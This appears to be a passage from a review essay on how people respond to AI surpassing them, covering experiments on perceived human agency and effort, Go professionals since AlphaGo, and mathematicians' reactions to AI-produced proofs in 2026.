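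A Chinese team, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), reached a different result in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*. They ran three experiments with 920 participants on what they call agency, the capacity to think and act. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about primitive ones, and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

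In the second experiment, people who read about capable robots also agreed more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring (5.10 out of 7, against 4.09). Xu and colleagues conclude that people protect their sense of being different by deciding that agency matters less to being human, a change that Santoro and Monin looked for but did not find.

The wording of the questions may explain the disagreement. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an ability was to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it was more essential for humans or for robots. On the second question, a person who has just learned that robots plan very well may move her answer towards robots because she now thinks planning is more essential for them, even if she thinks it is just as essential for humans as before. Even the people who had read about capable robots answered, on average, on the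 human side of the midpoint.

### The same slogans under a machine's name

Changing one's definition of humanity takes no effort, so it may be more revealing to see whether people do less. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested this with nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Participants learned that many people do not drink enough water, and then judged three slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told some participants that a human professional had written them and others that an AI system had. Participants rated how meaningful the task was and could then choose to write a slogan of their own.

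Crediting the slogans to AI made the task feel very slightly less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations. In about 52 of 100 random pairs, a person who thought a human had written the slogans would find the task more meaningful than a person who thought a machine had written them.

The effect on effort was larger. About 26 per cent of participants offered a slogan, and crediting the originals to AI lowered that figure by 3.4 percentage points, or 13 per cent of the average. The difference came mainly from the Dutch sample, so it is unclear how far it would hold elsewhere. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) in which people put more effort into a follow-up task after seeing an AI label, but that task involved continuing to read rather than inventing something.

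Participants rated the slogans as worse when they thought AI had written them, and they trusted the AI less than the human to write a good one, so few of them can have put in less effort because they felt outclassed. They may have thought that a campaign run with AI was not serious, or that nobody would read what they sent in. A superintelligence, by contrast, would write better slogans than people could, and they would know it. That might discourage them more, or they might write slogans for fun anyway.

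### Losing a game to a machine

One experiment, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, did make people feel beaten. Participants played a visual reasoning game against what they believed was an AI. The researchers invented the finishing times and told some participants they had won and others they had lost. They then measured the participants' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences.

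| Average rating | Told they had won | Told they had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.00 | 4.06 |
| Confidence at this kind of task | 3.63 | 3.30 |
| General confidence in one's abilities | 3.73 | 3.80 |
| Anxiety about AI | 2.34 | 2.40 |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. The effect on sense of agency (d = 0.59) is one of the larger effects in this area. A randomly chosen winner would report more control than a randomly chosen loser about 66 times in 100. Losers doubted their ability at the puzzle but not themselves in general, and they were no more anxious about AI than winners.

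The researchers also report an indirect link to anxiety, because people who felt less in control and less confident at the task tended to be more anxious about AI. The experiment does not establish which came first, since someone already nervous about AI may have been quicker to feel helpless when the game went badly.

The bigger problem is that everyone played against a supposed AI. The study compared losing with winning, so it can't show that losing to a machine is any worse than losing to a person. People who lost to a person might feel just as little in control. To find out, researchers would need two more groups who believed they were playing against a human.

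Questionnaires may also miss part of what people feel. In *Working with an online artificial partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) found that people who worked with an artificial partner rated their own control lower, while an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, went up. If the two measures can move in opposite directions, a low rating of control is weak evidence that a person has lost that feeling.

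### Weak prompts and long exposure

All these studies measured reactions to something small, such as an article, a label or a made-up score, usually within minutes. People who had lived for years among machines that surpassed them might react less strongly because they had got used to it, or more strongly because repeated losses are harder to dismiss than a single one. We cannot tell which from the size of a first reaction.

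The little evidence about longer periods suggests that the effects fade or are small. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment and several population studies. In the experiment, by Noy and Zhang, access to ChatGPT made people more satisfied with their jobs, but the improvement had disappeared two weeks later. One population study found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were generally no more or less satisfied with their jobs or lives than those in less exposed ones, although people who worked directly with AI reported slightly lower well-being. Another found that people in Finland who used AI more were about as happy in their jobs as those who used it less.

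*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes people who used AI in their daily lives and felt that it had made them more capable. Several said it helped them understand their own emotions or find words for them when talking to a partner or a manager. One woman, Charmaine, thought that she had become "quite different" since she began using AI. "Agency" here means what people feel able to do in their lives, which is broader than a sense of control over a puzzle. The sample also leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot, felt diminished and stopped using it. Still, these people were using a capable machine for their own ends, while the players in the puzzle game were competing against one, so the same machine could make a person feel stronger in one situation and outclassed in the other.

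Even these users lived in a world that still needed them. Nikolova and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but it accounted for only 5.2 per cent of all working hours. People in such surveys have mostly used AI as an assistant for part of the day, and their colleagues, customers and children still depend on them. An experimenter who tells a participant that a machine has beaten her at a puzzle cannot also make her live for twenty years in a society where nobody needs her to solve anything.

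## What happened to Go players and mathematicians when machines surpassed them

Professional Go players have lived for ten years with machines that beat them, and research mathematicians have lived for a few months with machines that prove results they could not. Both changes can serve as natural experiments. Researchers did not arrange them, but they happened at known times, so we can compare people's lives before and after.

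### Lee Sedol's defeat and retirement

In Go, two players compete for territory by taking turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Lee Sedol, a South Korean, turned professional at 12 and became the finest player of his generation. In March 2016 he played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, for a prize of a million dollars. He had expected it to be fun, "but fun with the presumption that I was going to win", he told The New York Times in an interview that The Star reprinted as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). More than 200 million people watched the match, and Lee lost every game but the fourth.

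Lee kept playing for more than three years. He submitted his retirement letter on 19 November 2019, aged 36, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He said he was retiring because he would not be at the top even if "frantic efforts" made him number one, since there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

He has since given other reasons. In 2024 he said he could no longer enjoy the game. In an interview with Yeon (2026), *I also lost my job to AI*, he said he had hoped to advance the game and guide other players, which became impossible once he had to follow AI himself. He added that he had learned Go as an art, which should have no right answers, but players now study with what amounts to an answer sheet.

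These losses are separate, because a player can give up hope of the highest rank and still enjoy the game, or lose interest in it while at the very top. Lee gave some of these reasons nearly seven years after he retired, so we can't be sure how much each one mattered to him in 2019.

Lee Se-dol now lectures at a university, designs board games, and has founded Go academies for children. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes a television series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he tries jobs that AI can't yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks. He told Yeon that he was still looking for his main occupation. This fits Scripter's argument that losing a source of meaning you have built your life around is still a loss, even if you have others. But he also said he would certainly play the match again, and that it was an honour to have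 been the first.

### Professional play before and after AlphaGo

Go professionals record their games move by move, so researchers can check whether they have played better since AlphaGo. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The researchers used KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, to score each move. If KataGo's preferred move gives a player a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's own move gives 52 per cent, the player's move scores 100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

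The scores hardly changed for 66 years. They rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

The researchers also measured originality. They found the first move at which each game differed from every earlier game on record and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first differed at move 10 scored 50. These scores tend to fall over time because the stock of known openings keeps growing, but they jumped after 2016.

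New moves also became better. Before AI, the move that first made a game differ from earlier games was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1 points, because these moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6.

Memorising the machine's moves does not seem to fully explain why players improved. When Shin and colleagues set aside the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent made a move that KataGo would not have made, which would have taken them out of any memorised sequence.

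A comparison of this kind can't rule out the effects of some other change in 2016 or 2017. A second study helps by comparing players with and without access to the programs. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also cites work by Choi and colleagues in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

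TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player, reads the data of Shin and colleagues as showing a minimal effect on human performance in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. The improvement is 0.6 percentage points per move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so it adds up to 18 percentage points in the chance of winning against an opponent who has not improved. That total is based on KataGo's estimates, which assume that both sides then play about as well as KataGo, and people often lose a lead later in the game. Openings have clearly improved by KataGo's standard, but whole games may have improved much less.

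### Go players since 2016

Better moves don't show that more people play Go, or that they find it as rewarding as before. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls the programs a boon to the game, because Lee's defeat made Go famous and players gained excellent teachers. It analyses 31,559 games by 1,852 people since 2016, but these come from a database of recorded games, not a count of everyone who plays. The International Go Federation tried to estimate the number of players in its *2016 Go Population Survey*, using figures from 51 countries. The survey ended on 27 February 2016, less than two weeks before Lee's first game, so it can only be a baseline for a later count.

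No human Go player has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict each one's chance of winning. A later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185, and someone 1,285 points behind should win about one game in 1,600. The best players now learn from the machines. Yangcheng Evening News's *The third Go match between human and machine begins* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, studies with AI for more than ten hours a day. His moves match its suggestions 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent.

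In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo. He began each with two stones already on the board, and KataGo could not calculate while he was thinking. He lost the first game after a third move he had not expected, and said he had wanted to ask for a restart. He won the other two. In *The night Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo* (technews, 2026) he says he lost the first game partly because he copied the AI's way of playing, and did better when he built up the board in his own style. So a player can learn most of what he knows from a machine and still have a style of his own.

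Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, wept after AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A leading professional named Kim says the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension", in a magazine article that towforce (2026) quotes in a chess forum. She and Shin Jin-seo still don't understand all of its moves. *Lee Sedol on the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) reports that Lee thinks the technology has helped the best players most and so widened the gap between professionals.

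Interviews with today's professionals are biased because reporters mostly meet the people who stayed. Lee left, but he is famous enough for reporters to follow him afterward. These accounts would leave out an average professional who gave up in 2018 or a gifted child who never started.

### The mathematicians' year

Mathematicians had much less time to adjust than Go players. Pagel counted how many of the famous open problems on Wikipedia's list were solved each year. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 were solved in 2026, all with AI.

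- **May:** An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that had stood for 80 years.
- **July:** Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra with an equation short enough for a tweet.
- **1 August:** OpenAI released ten new results at once.
- **8 September:** OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.
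- **20 November:** Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human has read.

On 24 July Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and that his colleagues should ask why they do mathematics (Howlett, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, 2026). By November he was calling the future "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026).

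Younger people sounded more desperate. The day after OpenAI's ten results, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that language models "pose an existential threat to the mathematical community", in an essay that Coda Story quotes. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked its president to declare an AI "emergency", according to Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*

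After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin wrote that he did not expect to be "actually needed to prove" a theorem ever again, and that machines had "forevermore dethroned" human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and then describes a talk that Ken Ono, who had left his university for an AI company, gave at Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ono told about 150 students and staff, who interrupted every slide, that students might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". When he said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid a bleak future, one student, hands trembling, asked what that meant. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posted the exchange online, complained that the article doesn't give Ono's answer.

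Aaronson and the students were mourning slightly different losses. A professor whose role disappears can still keep his salary, but a student may lose a career before it starts. The students also had somebody to be angry with, because the man telling them to prepare worked for a company that was helping to cause the change.

Almost all of this evidence comes from essays, interviews and one lecture. People who publish essays about a crisis probably feel it more strongly than colleagues who don't, so nobody can tell from these accounts what share of mathematicians are in distress. To find out, researchers would have to ask a random sample of mathematicians the same questions every year, and keep asking those who leave the field.

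### Three hopeful replies

In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) says the mathematicians he talks to worry less about jobs than about losing the experience of thinking. They love getting lost in a problem in the shower or in a queue for coffee, and it is hard to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. He takes hope partly from history. Abstract methods transformed mathematics from the late nineteenth century, and many people hated them. As late as 1964, the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared a colleague's abstract style to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden, and feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century.

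Mathematics did not perish as Siegel feared, but his fear was not simply foolish. He said that the new style had made his own contributions unintelligible, and the survival of mathematics did not restore the version he loved. The people who introduced that style were also mathematicians, with students to train and posts to fill. The history therefore shows that mathematicians can adapt to a strange new way of doing mathematics, but not that they will keep their place when machines do it.

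In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works for DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, offers an alternative to what she calls the checklist model, on which mathematics advances when somebody solves a problem on a list of important ones (Kasirzadeh 2026). On her "generative encounter" model, mathematics is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience. On this model, a machine could solve every problem on the list without finishing mathematics, because people keep revising what mathematics aims to do.

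Kasirzadeh's distinction helps mathematicians who feel that nothing is left to do. It is less help to those who fear that they won't be the ones doing the work, because a machine might also suggest new aims, and people might prefer its suggestions to theirs. She quotes a doctoral student, Kirwin Hampshire, who wrote of a "profound spiritual crisis" and feared that doing mathematics would become a quaint craft. That could happen even if mathematics never ran out of questions.

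Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* is by a mathematician who shares both the excitement and the grief. It points out that proving theorems has not always been the prized activity, since Euclid is famous largely for organising what others had found. Nor has the state always paid for research. The Medici supported Galileo, and Fermat worked in law. Scholars have valued a community of peers throughout, and the writer expects that to continue. The writer also expects people to keep up with AI by inventing better abstractions, like those that compressed centuries of physics into an undergraduate course.

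Another blogger's essay, *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, rejects nearly all of this. It predicts that machines will have better taste than people and will organise and teach the results better. People could study AI's mathematics only until the distance from school algebra to the frontier became too great to cover in one lifetime. The essay calls its predictions uncertain but states them as definite for simplicity. Experience can settle the disagreement over abstraction. If mathematicians can explain the Riemann proof to graduate students in ten years, *Math after AI* will look right on this point.

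### What people say they have lost

Only some of these losses involve anthropocentric meaning, which depends on humanity's place in the order of things. The table lists what each good depended on before the machines arrived.

| Loss | What the good depended on | Whether the loss is anthropocentric |
|---|---|---|
| Income and career | Somebody willing to pay | No |
| Being first | Nobody else having got there | Only if what matters is that some human was first |
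| Being needed | Nothing else doing the work as well | Yes, if the thought is that the world needs human mathematicians |
| Following the result | Being able to understand it | No |
| Belonging to a community | Other people who care about the same things | No |

Mathematicians always risked a colleague in another country proving their theorem first, but that disappointment had nothing to do with the rank of the human species. In 2019, by contrast, Lee minded that the best human would no longer be the best player. *AI after AlphaGo* (Jang, 2026) reports that he has since described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo as the difference between heaven and earth, to show how quickly people improve when they learn from AI. He seems able to accept that another person is far above him.

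Aaronson's remark contains one loss of each kind. "Dethroned" is about humanity's rank. Not being needed may also be about humanity, but it can be a more modest loss. A lecturer who wants a struggling student to need her help isn't claiming that humans have a special place in the universe, and she may still be needed if the student prefers to learn from a person.

Avigad's worry about thinking and Lee's about the answer sheet don't fit any row of the table. Both men describe an activity that gets worse when the answer is always available. A book of solutions could spoil a crossword in the same way, so this loss isn't anthropocentric either. Suits's definition of a game suggests that players could remedy this by agreeing not to look, but a professional who doesn't look will lose to rivals who use the answers.

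Much of the distress would therefore remain even if mathematicians gave up all pride in the human mind. Institutions could reduce several of these losses. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to abandon an "ownership culture" that rewards whoever publishes first. They propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire people and train students. That would reward understanding and give people reasons to meet. But mathematicians would still not be needed to prove theorems, and their salaries would depend on someone continuing to fund the departments.

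### Why the survival of chess is limited comfort

Many mathematicians expect mathematics to survive AI because people still play chess, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. *Math after AI* says chess is "actually thriving", but it gives no figures.

*Mathematics Without Mathematicians* takes this comfort more seriously than the others it discusses, but gives a good reason to doubt it. A brilliant chess game doesn't help anyone predict a planet's orbit or design a drug, so nobody outside chess gains by replacing the players with machines, and few people want to watch two programs play each other. But governments and companies pay for mathematics partly because it is useful. If a machine supplies the useful part faster and more cheaply, they have less reason to pay people for it.

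The comparison also assumes that mathematics is like a game, which mathematicians tend to deny when someone uses that likeness to argue against them. Boston Review describes an argument that has circulated among mathematicians, that AI solved Go, Go and mathematics are both games, and so AI will solve mathematics. Anyone who rejects this argument because mathematics is more than a game can't then take reassurance from the survival of Go.

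Mathematics also differs from chess because a theorem stays proved. Two people who sit down to play chess start a new contest, and a machine's victory elsewhere doesn't affect it. Someone can still enjoy working out a proof for herself, but once a machine has settled the Riemann hypothesis, no person can be the first to do so.

The comfort does apply to people who do mathematics for pleasure or in competitions, and they could go on as chess players have. But even they may need other people who share their interest. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* gives an example from programming. Its author still writes code for fun, but says that the people who used to discuss programming languages online now discuss how to manage AI agents, and wonders whether anyone would use a new language.

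Employers would need another reason to hire professional mathematicians. *Math after AI* suggests education, which has long been one of mathematicians' main occupations, and argues that people will need it more if they want to keep control of powerful machines. It also argues that handing research over entirely would be unwise. Nobody can tell in advance which idle questions will matter, and it may take decades to learn whether machines had been working on the right ones. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, which now underlies the codes that armies and banks rely on.
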